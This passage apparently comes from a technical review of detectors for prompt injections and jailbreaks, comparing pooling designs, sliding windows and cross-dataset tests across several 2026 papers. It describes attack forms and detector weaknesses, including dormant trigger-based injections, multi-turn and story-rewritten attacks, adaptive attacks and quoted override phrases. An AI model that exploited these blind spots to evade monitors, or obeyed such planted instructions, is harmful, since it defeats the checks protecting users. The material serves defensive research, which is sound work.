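If a detector wrongly flags one benign window in 1,000 and its mistakes are independent, it will flag 18% of benign documents with 200 windows and 86% of those with 2,000. To flag only 5% of benign documents with 200 windows, it could make no more than one mistake in about 3,900 windows. Raising the threshold reduces these mistakes but lets more attacks through.

Larger windows give a detector fewer chances to raise a false alarm, but they also surround an injection with more harmless text. *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark for injections in long texts, found that most of the detectors it tested missed more attacks and raised fewer false alarms as the windows grew. None achieved a good balance at any window size.

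*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compared max and mean pooling on a related problem, detecting invented claims in long answers from language models. Max pooling did better than mean pooling in all six settings, and both did better than probes that used only one fixed position. For one model, max pooling's lead in AUROC grew from 8.1 to 12.1 points when the length limit rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens. The prompts and the mix of labels also changed, so length may not be the only reason.

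### Probes trained on short prompts

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied pooling over much longer texts in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect users asking for help with cyberattacks. These requests are not injections, but detecting them also requires finding a short hostile passage in a large amount of harmless text. A probe receives one vector of the model's internal values for each token, so for the longest prompts it must reduce about a million vectors to one score.

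None of the 3,175 training examples were long. For the long tests, the researchers combined requests with whole code repositories, and the benign prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They placed each harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. They trained most of the designs from 100 random starting points, then used short prompts to pick the best version and set its threshold.

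The table shows how each design combines the tokens and gives error rates in percent. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. MultiMax has several sets of scoring weights, called heads, and adds up the highest token score from each. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, produced one of the designs after trying about 2,500.

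| Probe | How it combines the tokens | Long attacks missed | Long benign prompts flagged | Short attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Mean of all token scores | 99.1 | 0.5 | 13.7 |
| Linear, moving average | Highest value of a running average | 1.7 | 13.6 | 11.4 |
| Attention | Weighted mean of all tokens | 87.9 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| Attention, switched to MultiMax after training | Highest token score from each head | 0.0 | 44.0 | 8.4 |
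| MultiMax | The same, in training too | 0.4 | 7.8 | 15.3 |
| Rolling attention | Highest weighted mean of ten neighbouring tokens | 3.0 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| AlphaEvolve's design | Highest and lowest values of learned features | 4.8 | 1.7 | 9.7 |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | Weighted mean of all tokens | 1.3 | 1.2 | 9.4 |

The linear probe that averages over tokens caught 86% of short attacks but less than 1% of long ones. The attention probe, which learns how to weight each token, did little better. In a long prompt, the harmless tokens can still outweigh the hostile ones. If ten hostile tokens each get 1,000 times the weight of a harmless token, they carry 91% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but only about 1% in a prompt of 900,000. The attention probe flagged no long benign prompts and missed most of the attacks, so it triggered too rarely, although the paper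 at one point describes its problem as overtriggering.

Taking the maximum caught nearly all the attacks but raised false alarms. A MultiMax probe with 20 heads missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of long benign prompts. The thresholds came from short prompts, in which far fewer tokens can score highly by accident. The rolling probe probably avoids many of these false alarms because a single stray token affects a ten-token average less than it affects a maximum. Kramár and colleagues note that convolutional text classifiers such as Kim's already took the maximum over local windows.

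The attention probe also handled long prompts once the researchers included them in its training data, but this made training 22 times as expensive. Better pooling therefore achieved much the same result at far lower cost. The comparison slightly favours the new designs, because the AlphaEvolve search used some long prompts to choose between candidates, and the researchers selected the rolling probe as their main design after seeing the test results.

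Small differences between the successful probes mean little. The paper gives conflicting sizes for the long-attack test, but most of the percentages fit a set of 231 prompts. In a set of that size, 1.7% and 3.0% differ by only three attacks.

None of these probes is exactly invariant to position. The pooling step treats every position alike, but Gemini computes each token's vector from the token and the text before it, so the same request can produce different vectors at the start and end of a document. The results combine all three placements, so they don't show whether injections were harder to detect in some than in others.

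### Attacks that better pooling did not catch

The study also tested shifts other than length. The next table compares the rolling probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which received each prompt with instructions to classify it. The figures are percentages.

| Test | Rolling attention probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Long attacks missed | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4 | 8.7 |
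| Attacks over several turns missed | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 42.5 | 20.7 |
| Benign security conversations flagged | 11.5 | 19.7 |

The multi-turn attacks start as innocent conversations and gradually become harmful. The evidence is spread out, so there is no single obvious passage for a maximum over ten-token windows to pick up. The training data also contained only 41 such conversations.

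For the rewritten attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro turned each request into a story, and an automated check confirmed that the model's reply was still harmful. The researchers first let the attacking model learn from its failures over up to ten turns. This worked no better than repeating the first attempt, so the final test used a single attempt without feedback. An attacker who could keep testing variations against the probe might do better. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

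The moving-average probe missed only 5.4% of the multi-turn attacks and 14.2% of the rewritten attacks. But it also flagged 75.4% of the benign security conversations, so it was poor at distinguishing them from attacks.

Combining the rolling probe with a language model gave a lower overall error than using either alone, although the margins of error were wide. The researchers sent Gemini 2.5 Flash only the 8% of prompts about which the probe was least certain.

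### Encoding before averaging

Averaging loses less information if the network processes each item first. Suppose one input has the values 0 and 1, and another has 0.5 and 0.5. Both average 0.5, so a classifier that receives only the average can't tell them apart. If the network first subtracts 0.5 from each value and replaces negative results with 0, the averages become 0.25 and 0.

*AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared these two orders in an injection detector. The detector uses a language model's attention values, which measure how strongly the model connects each token of an input with each token of the instruction governing the task. Each pair of tokens has a vector with one value per attention head per layer. The "Avg-first" version averages these vectors and classifies the result. The "Enc-first" version passes each vector through the same small network before averaging.

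The researchers used GPT-4o to create a benchmark covering eight domains, such as coding and shopping, with ten AI agents in each. The detector has to decide whether an input contains an instruction that conflicts with the task, an instruction that supports it, or no instruction. For the within-domain tests, they trained on examples from eight agents and tested on examples from the other two. For the cross-domain tests, they trained on four domains and tested on the other four. The table gives accuracy in percent for text returned by tools, and its cross-domain figures are for one of the two train-test directions.

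| Language model | Within domains, Avg-first | Within domains, Enc-first | Across domains, Avg-first | Across domains, Enc-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 96 | 98 | 92 | 98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 98 | 91 | 94 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | 98 | 90 | 96 |

In the other direction, the gap for Qwen3-8B was only one point, 93% against 94%. Many of the errors came from confusing supporting instructions with text that had no instruction, which matters less for security than missing an attack.

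Encoding first also helped on outside benchmarks, though less consistently. On one test of conflicting instructions, it lowered Qwen3-8B's missed attacks from 14% to 4% and its false alarms from 8% to 3%. On a second benchmark, it lowered Llama's false alarms from 15% to 6% but raised its missed attacks from 0% to at most 2%. Qwen3-8B's false alarms there fell from 3% to 0%, but its missed attacks rose from 0% to about 5%.

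The order of the steps may not explain the whole gain, because the Enc-first network has four layers of weights and the Avg-first network has two. Both versions also end with a mean, and the example tool responses that Jia and colleagues print are only a few sentences long, so the results don't show whether either version could find one hostile sentence in a long report.

Jia and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, which repeatedly altered the injected text to lower the detector's confidence while still controlling the language model. After 50 steps, the detector missed 5% to 8% of attacks, up from 0%. But the alterations also made the attack less effective. The injected text controlled the language model in only 17% to 20% of cases, down from 41% to 49%.

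### Sliding windows and dormant instructions

Some injections take effect only after a later event. For example, a web page might contain an instruction for an AI assistant to end its reply with "banana" when the user says thanks. Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, call such instructions explosive prompts and built a detector for them, DeFuse.

DeFuse splits a document into 15-word windows, starting a new one every five words, and gives the document the score of its highest-scoring window. FastText, a quick method of turning words into vectors, converts each window, and a linear classifier then scores it. The training attacks had no surrounding text, so the classifier couldn't learn to associate attacks with particular kinds of document.

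The researchers inserted attacks at five positions in 100-word email extracts, from the beginning to the end. The detector's AUROC was between 0.9998 and 0.9999 at every position. This is direct evidence that it works equally well wherever the attack appears, at least in short texts.

They then varied the document length and put each attack in the middle. The percentages are the share of benign documents that DeFuse flagged, either at its default threshold or at one low enough to catch every attack in the test.

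| Words | Windows in a benign document | AUROC | Flagged at the default threshold | Flagged when catching every attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 1.0000 | 6.4 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 18 | 0.9999 | 30.6 | 3.0 |
| 500 | 98 | 0.9996 | 85.6 | 5.6 |
| 2,000 | 398 | 0.9978 | 100 | 29.6 |

At 2,000 words, DeFuse still ranked nearly all attacks above benign documents, but every benign document exceeded the default threshold. Szczepaniak and colleagues explain these false positives with the formula for N independent windows. The formula correctly predicts that the false-positive rate rises with document length, but it overestimates the rate. Based on the 20-word result, it gives 45% for benign documents of 100 words and 96% for those of 500 words, compared with the measured 31% and 86%. Neighbouring windows share ten of their 15 words, so their errors tend to occur together.

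A developer can correct for this by raising the threshold for longer documents. Without that correction, a threshold chosen to flag 5% of ordinary emails flagged 84% of a set of government reports, half of which had more than 6,690 words.

The choice of threshold also determined how well DeFuse protected a working AI agent. Without a defence, 34.3% of the explosive prompts succeeded, and DeFuse reduced this to 3.0% at a threshold with a 5% false-positive rate. The researchers also tried for a 1% rate, but no threshold could achieve it because 4.5% of the benign texts had scores of almost exactly 1. The stricter threshold they used instead flagged only 0.1% of benign texts but let 25.8% of the prompts succeed.

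Windows also limit what a detector can recognise. With these settings, only passages of up to 11 words are certain to fit inside one window. If an attacker put the trigger on one page and the command on another, no window would contain both.

### How new were the test attacks?

Szczepaniak and colleagues generated their attacks from five pools of components: 32 sentence patterns, about 89 optional opening phrases, ten condition words such as "if" and "once", 24 triggers and 104 commands. To test DeFuse on unseen attacks, they used 70% of the components in each pool for training and 30% for testing. They repeated this ten times with different splits and removed any test components that overlapped with the training text.

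When the attacks were placed inside 100-word emails, the average AUROC was 0.977. DeFuse caught 88.0% of the attacks and flagged 4.7% of benign emails. These figures come from a version of the pools with more natural phrasing, and the original pools gave similar results. In a separate test at the same length, with attacks from the generator that supplied the training data, DeFuse caught every attack and flagged 3.6% of benign emails. Many of the misses therefore seem to be due to new components, although the split test also used a smaller training set.

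When the attacks appeared without an email around them, the AUROC was 0.9999. The researchers distrust this figure because either real generalisation or a shortcut could produce a score so close to 1. An isolated command differs from a complete email in many ways unrelated to being an attack. For instance, in an early version of another test in the same paper, isolated attacks had about 20 words and benign texts about 120, so a classifier could do almost perfectly by measuring length.

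The split test is close to a test on unseen combinations, such as SCAN's "Add jump" test. That test withheld only combinations of familiar words, whereas DeFuse also had to handle new components, which is harder in one respect. But every test attack still combined a condition, a trigger and a command, and the same kinds of malicious goal appeared in training and testing. The test therefore shows that DeFuse can recognise a familiar structure in new wording, but not that it can recognise a new kind of attack.

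The experiment also doesn't show how much sharing one classifier across positions helps, because it has no comparison with separate weights for each position. The researchers didn't test an attacker who rephrases the condition to avoid detection, and they identify that test as the most important next step.

### When position and source matter

A detector can ignore where an instruction appears on a page, but it must account for whether the instruction came from the page or from the user. The source doesn't always determine the label, though. Jia and colleagues give the example of a writing assistant whose grammar tool returns the advice "use active voice for clarity". This instruction comes from an outside source but supports the user's task. A detector that flagged every instruction in a tool's output would block it. AlignSentinel avoids this by comparing the text with the instruction that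 has priority. For a tool's output, that is the user's request, and for a user's message, it is the developer's system prompt.

One of their comparisons suggests how much this context helps. They trained an ordinary text classifier on the same user messages, but without the system prompts. On average across the eight domains, it missed 17% of attacks and flagged 13% of benign messages. Both versions of AlignSentinel had error rates of at most 1% in every domain. AlignSentinel also uses a language model's internal values, so context may not explain the entire difference.

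Even within one source, a detector may need the surrounding text to tell a quoted attack from a real one. *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026) tested detectors on 2,386 benign security documents, many of which quoted or discussed attacks. A classifier based on word patterns flagged 51.9% of them, and the smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 flagged 21.3%. A short window may contain a quoted attack but not the sentence that introduces it as an example.

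The software also has to track each passage's source as a conversation continues. Szczepaniak and colleagues tested a Llama model that its developers had trained to ignore instructions in retrieved data. Every ordinary injection failed, but 11.8% of the explosive prompts succeeded, all of them after the user had said the trigger phrase. The researchers attribute this to the instruction being part of the conversation history by then, which the model treated as trusted.

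## Do these designs catch new kinds of attack and harmful content?

No built-in invariance connects an injected sentence about readers who end their summary with "banana" to training attacks like "ignore instructions". To measure how well a detector handles such texts, researchers have to test it on sources or kinds of attack that they left out of its training data.

### Leaving one source out of training

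Developers often pool several collections of attacks and benign texts, shuffle them and set some texts aside for testing, so every collection appears in both the training and the test data. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compared this procedure with leave-one-dataset-out testing, which trains a detector on all the collections except one, tests it on the missing one, and repeats this for each collection.

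The benchmark had about 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious, in 17 collections of harmful requests, jailbreaks, injections and benign texts. The detectors were probes that used a language model's activations at the end of the user's message. The table gives their AUROC.

| Language model | Shuffled collections | Collection left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
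| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

With Llama, the probe ranked an attack below a benign text in 0.4% of pairs in the shuffled test and in 8.8% when the collection was new. Some of this increase may arise because the calculation pools scores from 17 separately trained probes, which may not share a scale.

Results varied widely between collections. The probe flagged 0.8% of ordinary office emails from Enron when its training data included other Enron emails, but 17.4% when it didn't. On a collection of jailbreaks and instruction overrides that was half benign, its accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1%. On another mixed collection, it fell by only 1.2 points.

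### Clues about the source

Six of the collections contain only attacks and five contain only benign texts, so a detector can do well on them by recognising the collection. If all the emails in the training data are benign, for example, the detector can learn to treat an email's layout as a sign that a text is harmless. The collections are easy to tell apart. When Fomin trained a classifier to identify a text's collection from the same internal values, it was right 89.1% of the time.

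To study these clues, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts a model's internal values into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept. Fomin trained a classifier on the features and calculated

retention of feature j = smallest value, over all collections i, of (weight of j without collection i) / (weight of j with every collection).

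A feature's retention is the fraction of its weight that remains when one collection is missing. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. With Llama, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts. One of them was much more active on attacks than on benign texts, yet it kept only 3% of its weight when one collection was missing.

The 28% depends on the cut-off, falling to 14% at 0.3 and rising to 56% at 0.7. Removing the 14 shortcuts also changed the AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points, because other features made up for them. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the drop on new collections.

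### Making a probe ignore the source

One of Fomin's attempts to close the gap amounts to building in an invariance. The probe turns a list of internal values h into the score w · h + b. Fomin identified 16 directions in the space of these values that best distinguish the collections, and removed the part of h that lies along them. Call this operation P. For any change v along the 16 directions,

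w · P(h + v) + b = w · P(h) + b,

so the score is exactly invariant to such changes.

Removing the 16 directions lowered overall performance on new collections by 1.75 percentage points, while removing 16 random directions changed it by only 0.02 points. The effect differed greatly between collections. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on LLMail, a set of emails with injected instructions, and fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent, a set of attacks hidden in tool responses. The directions that identify a collection evidently also help to distinguish attacks from benign texts, so the assumed symmetry was partly false.

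Of the experiments here, this one comes closest to isolating the effect of a built-in invariance on real attack data, because it compared the same kind of probe, trained on the same texts, with and without the invariance. But Fomin estimated the directions from the data, so we can't infer from the result how an invariance to a known, harmless change of text would perform. Six other methods, such as giving small collections more weight, changed overall performance by between −1.0 and +0.7 points.

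### Leaving out a whole kind of attack

A new collection may still resemble one in the training data. In a harder test, Fomin left out every collection in a category at once. The table gives the percentage of texts that the Llama probe classified correctly.

| Category tested | One collection left out | Whole category left out |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 71.1 | 44.6 |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8 | 69.8 |
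| Indirect injections | 62.3 | 61.6 |
| Benign texts | 94.2 | 90.5 |

The harmful requests come from two collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, whose texts produce similar internal values. Training on one apparently helped the probe detect requests from the other. When trained on neither, the probe missed more than half of the requests.

For jailbreaks and indirect injections, leaving the whole category out of training made little difference. The probe may have learned something general about these attacks, but the training data probably still included similar ones, since several mixed collections contain jailbreaks and instruction overrides. Training on more attacks of the same kind can even reduce accuracy. On LLMail, accuracy rose by 9.9 points when the other collections of indirect injections were left out.

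Among the harmful requests, the probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench when each was left out of training. A probe on the much larger Llama 3.3 70B caught between 45.5% and 51.7% of HarmBench, depending on the layer. Moving the smaller model's probe to the last token before the reply raised detection on HarmBench to 65.0% but lowered it on LLMail from 71.4% to 29.1%. A developer who doesn't know which kind of text to expect can't choose the better position in advance.

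### Indirect attacks and AI agents

Fomin also compared the Llama probe with two ready-made classifiers, Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard, and with Llama 3.1 8B instructed to judge each text. The probe is shown at two thresholds and was not trained on the collection used to test it. The figures are percentages.

| Texts flagged | Prompt Guard 2 | Llama Guard | Llama as judge | Probe, threshold 0.5 | Probe, threshold 0.9 |
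|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 36.7 | 97.4 | 85.8 | 69.7 | 64.7 |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5 | 28.9 | 60.0 | 71.2 | 59.5 |
| Indirect injections | 37.3 | 27.4 | 7.1 | 66.7 | 53.1 |
| Attacks in tool responses | not tested | not tested | 21.5 | 99.2 | 91.5 |
| Benign texts | 0.4 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 6.8 | 3.7 |

The three other detectors caught only 7% to 37% of indirect injections. Prompt Guard 2 raised far fewer false alarms than the others, so it might have caught more attacks at a lower threshold. The judge's result depended heavily on its instructions. In a related test, four versions of the judge caught between 11% and 93% of indirect injections, but the one that caught 93% also wrongly flagged 18.9% of benign texts.

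The probe's 99.2% detection rate on tool responses doesn't show that it can tell attacks from benign tool responses, because the benchmark's only tool responses come from InjecAgent, which contains only attacks. A probe that flagged every tool response would have scored 100%. When InjecAgent was held out of training, the training data had no examples of its format, so the score on that format may have been largely due to chance. This would explain why the probe on Qwen3.5 2B caught none of the attacks. With Llama 3.3 70B, the probe caught 28.7% at one layer and 64.8% at another.

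### One set of jailbreaks, three tests

Leave-one-dataset-out testing shows how much performance a detector loses on new data, but not whether another design would lose less. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of classifier on prompts from nine public sources. To test on familiar sources, they mixed all nine and split the prompts at random into training and test sets. To test on unseen sources, they trained on four and tested on the other five. To test on disguised prompts, they altered the prompts from the first test by replacing letters with digits and adding typing errors and invisible characters.

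The simplest classifiers used TF-IDF, which represents a text by how often it contains each word or short sequence, with less weight on common ones. The researchers fed these numbers to a support vector machine (SVM), which computes a weighted sum of them, or to LightGBM or random forest, which both combine many decision trees. They also trained two transformers, DeBERTa-v3 and Gemma 2 2B, and Mamba-130M, a network that reads a text in order and keeps a running summary.

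| Classifier | Familiar sources, F1 | Unseen sources, attacks caught | Unseen sources, benign prompts flagged | Disguised prompts, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, words | 0.964 | 27.0% | 7 of 100 | 0.910 |
| SVM, character sequences | 0.959 | 24.1% | 1 of 100 | 0.933 |
| LightGBM | 0.968 | 26.0% | 3 of 100 | 0.948 |
| Random forest | 0.960 | 6.0% | 0 of 100 | 0.939 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.963 | 47.9% | about 19 of 100 | 0.684 |
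| Gemma 2 2B | 0.974 | 66.5% | about 22 of 100 | 0.687 |
| Mamba-130M | 0.960 | 97.5% | 42 of 100 | 0.927 |

All the classifiers performed about equally well on familiar sources. The unseen-source test had 3,196 attacks and only 100 benign prompts, so a program that flagged everything would reach an F1 score of 0.985, slightly higher than Mamba's 0.981. The table therefore gives both missed attacks and false alarms, with most of the benign counts calculated from other published figures.

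The TF-IDF classifiers are almost perfectly invariant to position, because moving a phrase within a text changes only the counts of sequences that cross the phrase's edges. Yet they caught at most 27% of attacks from unseen sources. At least two of those sources, AdvBench and HarmBench, consist mainly of plain harmful requests, which position invariance can't connect to the jailbreak phrases, such as "pretend you are", used in many of the training prompts.

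The two SVMs in the table differ only in whether they count words or sequences of three to five characters. Using character sequences raised F1 on disguised text from 0.910 to 0.933 but slightly lowered the share of attacks caught from unseen sources. Like the windows of a character-level network, character sequences keep part of a respelled word intact but provide no information about new wording.

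Majhi and colleagues built a pipeline that ran hand-written patterns first, then LightGBM, and passed only uncertain cases to Mamba. The first two stages missed 2,307 of the 3,196 attacks from unseen sources. Mamba caught only 397 of these, because LightGBM had labelled most of the others benign with high confidence, so the pipeline never passed them on.

The researchers also created 500 conversations that begin innocently and build up to a known attack over five messages. LightGBM flagged every conversation, usually by the second message, while the word-based SVM usually didn't flag one until the fifth, which repeated the attack word for word. The researchers attribute LightGBM's perfect score partly to the conversations' fixed templates. All the conversations led to attacks, so the test couldn't measure false alarms.

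### How the training data changed the ranking

Majhi and colleagues conclude that the simple classifiers are best at detecting disguised prompts and Mamba is best on prompts from unseen sources. Other results in the paper suggest that these differences came more from the training data than from the design. The table compares each kind of classifier's F1 scores in the main comparison with its scores in other tests, where the classifiers had apparently trained on undisguised prompts from all nine sources.

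| Classifier | Test | Main comparison | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | Unseen sources | 0.412 | 0.991 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | Unseen sources | 0.645 | 0.969 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Unseen sources | 0.795 | 0.997 |
| LightGBM | Disguised prompts | 0.948 | 0.346 |

The mixed training set was a random 70% of the prompts from all nine sources, so the five "unseen" sources were no longer unseen. Unless the researchers removed the overlap, the training set also contained most of the test prompts.

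Mamba's lead on unseen sources may have the same cause. Majhi and colleagues used one trained Mamba model for all three tests, and their description of its training doesn't mention leaving out the five test sources. Its training also included disguised prompts, which probably helped in the disguise test.

LightGBM's 0.948 on disguised prompts also seems to come from training on disguised examples. The paper lists a disguised training set of 27,641 prompts, but describes this test as one for classifiers trained on undisguised text. With undisguised training, LightGBM apparently scored 0.346. The two transformers scored 0.684 and 0.687, slightly below the 0.697 that flagging every disguised prompt would have scored. DeBERTa flagged about three-quarters of the benign disguised prompts, while Gemma missed 44% of the attacks.

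A small version of Llama Guard scored exactly 0 in all three tests, which is also hard to believe. Majhi and colleagues explain that it looks for harmful content, while jailbreak phrases are not harmful in themselves. That can't explain why it missed plain harmful requests, which it is designed to detect. In Fomin's test, Llama Guard caught 97.4% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench.

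### When every model has the same training examples

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* allows a fairer comparison, because all the models trained for it used the same 694 prompts. Two of these models differ only in how they represent a text. Both use logistic regression, a simple weighted sum, but one applies it to TF-IDF counts of words and word pairs, and the other to embeddings from a pretrained model that was left unchanged. The other two models are pretrained transformers that were trained further.

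The table shows results on text from the training sources and on a second test set, which combines HarmBench's harmful requests with ordinary instructions from another collection. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for attacks and benign texts. The last column shows the share of attacks caught when the threshold is set to flag 5% of benign texts.

| Model | Familiar sources, macro-F1 | HarmBench, macro-F1 | HarmBench, attacks caught |
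|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 0.60 | 0.50 | 27.8% |
| Unchanged embeddings | 0.83 | 0.72 | 41.5% |
| RoBERTa | 0.95 | 0.75 | 58.3% |
| DeBERTa | 0.93 | 0.75 | 52.2% |

Pretrained embeddings raised macro-F1 on HarmBench by 22 points over TF-IDF with the same training prompts and simple classifier. Pretraining may place an unfamiliar harmful request near a familiar one, just as it places "disregard" near "ignore". Training the whole transformer added only about three more points of macro-F1, but the gain was larger at the stricter threshold.

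The ranking changed on a set that combined injections with NotInject's harmless texts, which contain typical attack words. TF-IDF had the highest macro-F1 on this set, 0.81. The researchers suggest that the attacks in this set are easy to recognise by their vocabulary, so the result may not carry over to other attacks. At a 5% false-positive rate, however, DeBERTa caught 60% of attacks and TF-IDF caught 54%. DeBERTa's catch rate varied widely, with a standard deviation of 37 points across three versions of the training set.

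The researchers then added features for phrases that often signal an attack, such as a request to disregard the rules or take on a new role. The TF-IDF model's macro-F1 rose from 0.50 to 0.56 on HarmBench. On the set with NotInject's texts, macro-F1 fell from 0.81 to 0.62, and the share of attacks caught at a 5% false-positive rate fell from 54% to 5%. The features encoded a designer's belief that these phrases indicate an attack, which is often true, but NotInject's texts were chosen to contain them innocently.

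The performance of LLM Guard, an existing product that the researchers didn't retrain, also depended on the test set. Its macro-F1 was 0.72 on a standard collection of injections, close to the best of the researchers' own models. On the set with NotInject's texts, its macro-F1 was 0.45, and it caught only 0.3% of attacks at a 5% false-positive rate.

### New kinds of benign text

A detector also has to recognise benign texts unlike those in its training data. *PIDS-Bench* trained a TF-IDF classifier and two transformers, DistilBERT and DeBERTa, on the same 27,093 texts. One of its test sets contained 872 benign texts from public sources about security and related subjects. A detector with an F1 score above 0.98 on ordinary test data still flagged about a third of them.

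The researchers then tried every threshold for each detector, with five training runs per design. No threshold met both of their targets, an F1 score of at least 0.95 on ordinary test data and a false-positive rate of at most 10% on the public security texts. The lowest false-positive rates they report are 22.6% for DeBERTa, 24.1% for TF-IDF and 27.7% for DistilBERT. These small differences suggest that changing the architecture alone would not have solved the problem.

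The procedure for choosing a threshold was also unreliable. Across five training runs of DeBERTa that differed only in their random starting points, the best threshold on the validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. A single training run would not have revealed this instability.

Other changes of subject caused different errors, which an average over all subjects would hide. DistilBERT caught only 43.5% of attacks in text about code, although it caught nearly all attacks in other fields. TF-IDF still caught attacks in legal text but wrongly flagged 25.2% of benign legal texts.

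Most of the false alarms on public texts remained after training on benign examples that resemble attacks. Much of the difficulty came from benign texts structured like injections, whatever their source. The researchers did not test training examples that match the public texts, so those might still help.

### Harmful content and retraining

There is less evidence on hate speech and toxic comments, because Majhi and colleagues tested classifiers for these only on familiar data. On hate speech, Gemma had an F1 score of 0.915, DeBERTa 0.889 and LightGBM 0.872. On toxic comments, a simple word-based classifier scored 0.508 with 100 features and 0.510 with 20,000. The researchers attribute the low scores on toxic comments to subjective labels and the rarity of such comments in the data. An invariance to spelling or position would not change either of these.

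Developers can also retrain a detector when new kinds of attack appear, but this can make it worse at detecting the content it was trained on earlier. Majhi and colleagues first trained Mamba on hate speech, toxic comments and personal data, then on jailbreaks and disguised prompts. The second round raised its F1 score on jailbreaks from 0.032 to 0.960, but lowered its score on toxic comments from 0.628 to 0.301 and on hate speech from 0.859 to 0.803. Keeping older examples in the training data might reduce this loss, but the experiment didn't test that.

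All these tests use fixed datasets, and attackers who adapt to a defence can do much better. Fomin cites work by Nasr and colleagues (2025), who got past twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections.
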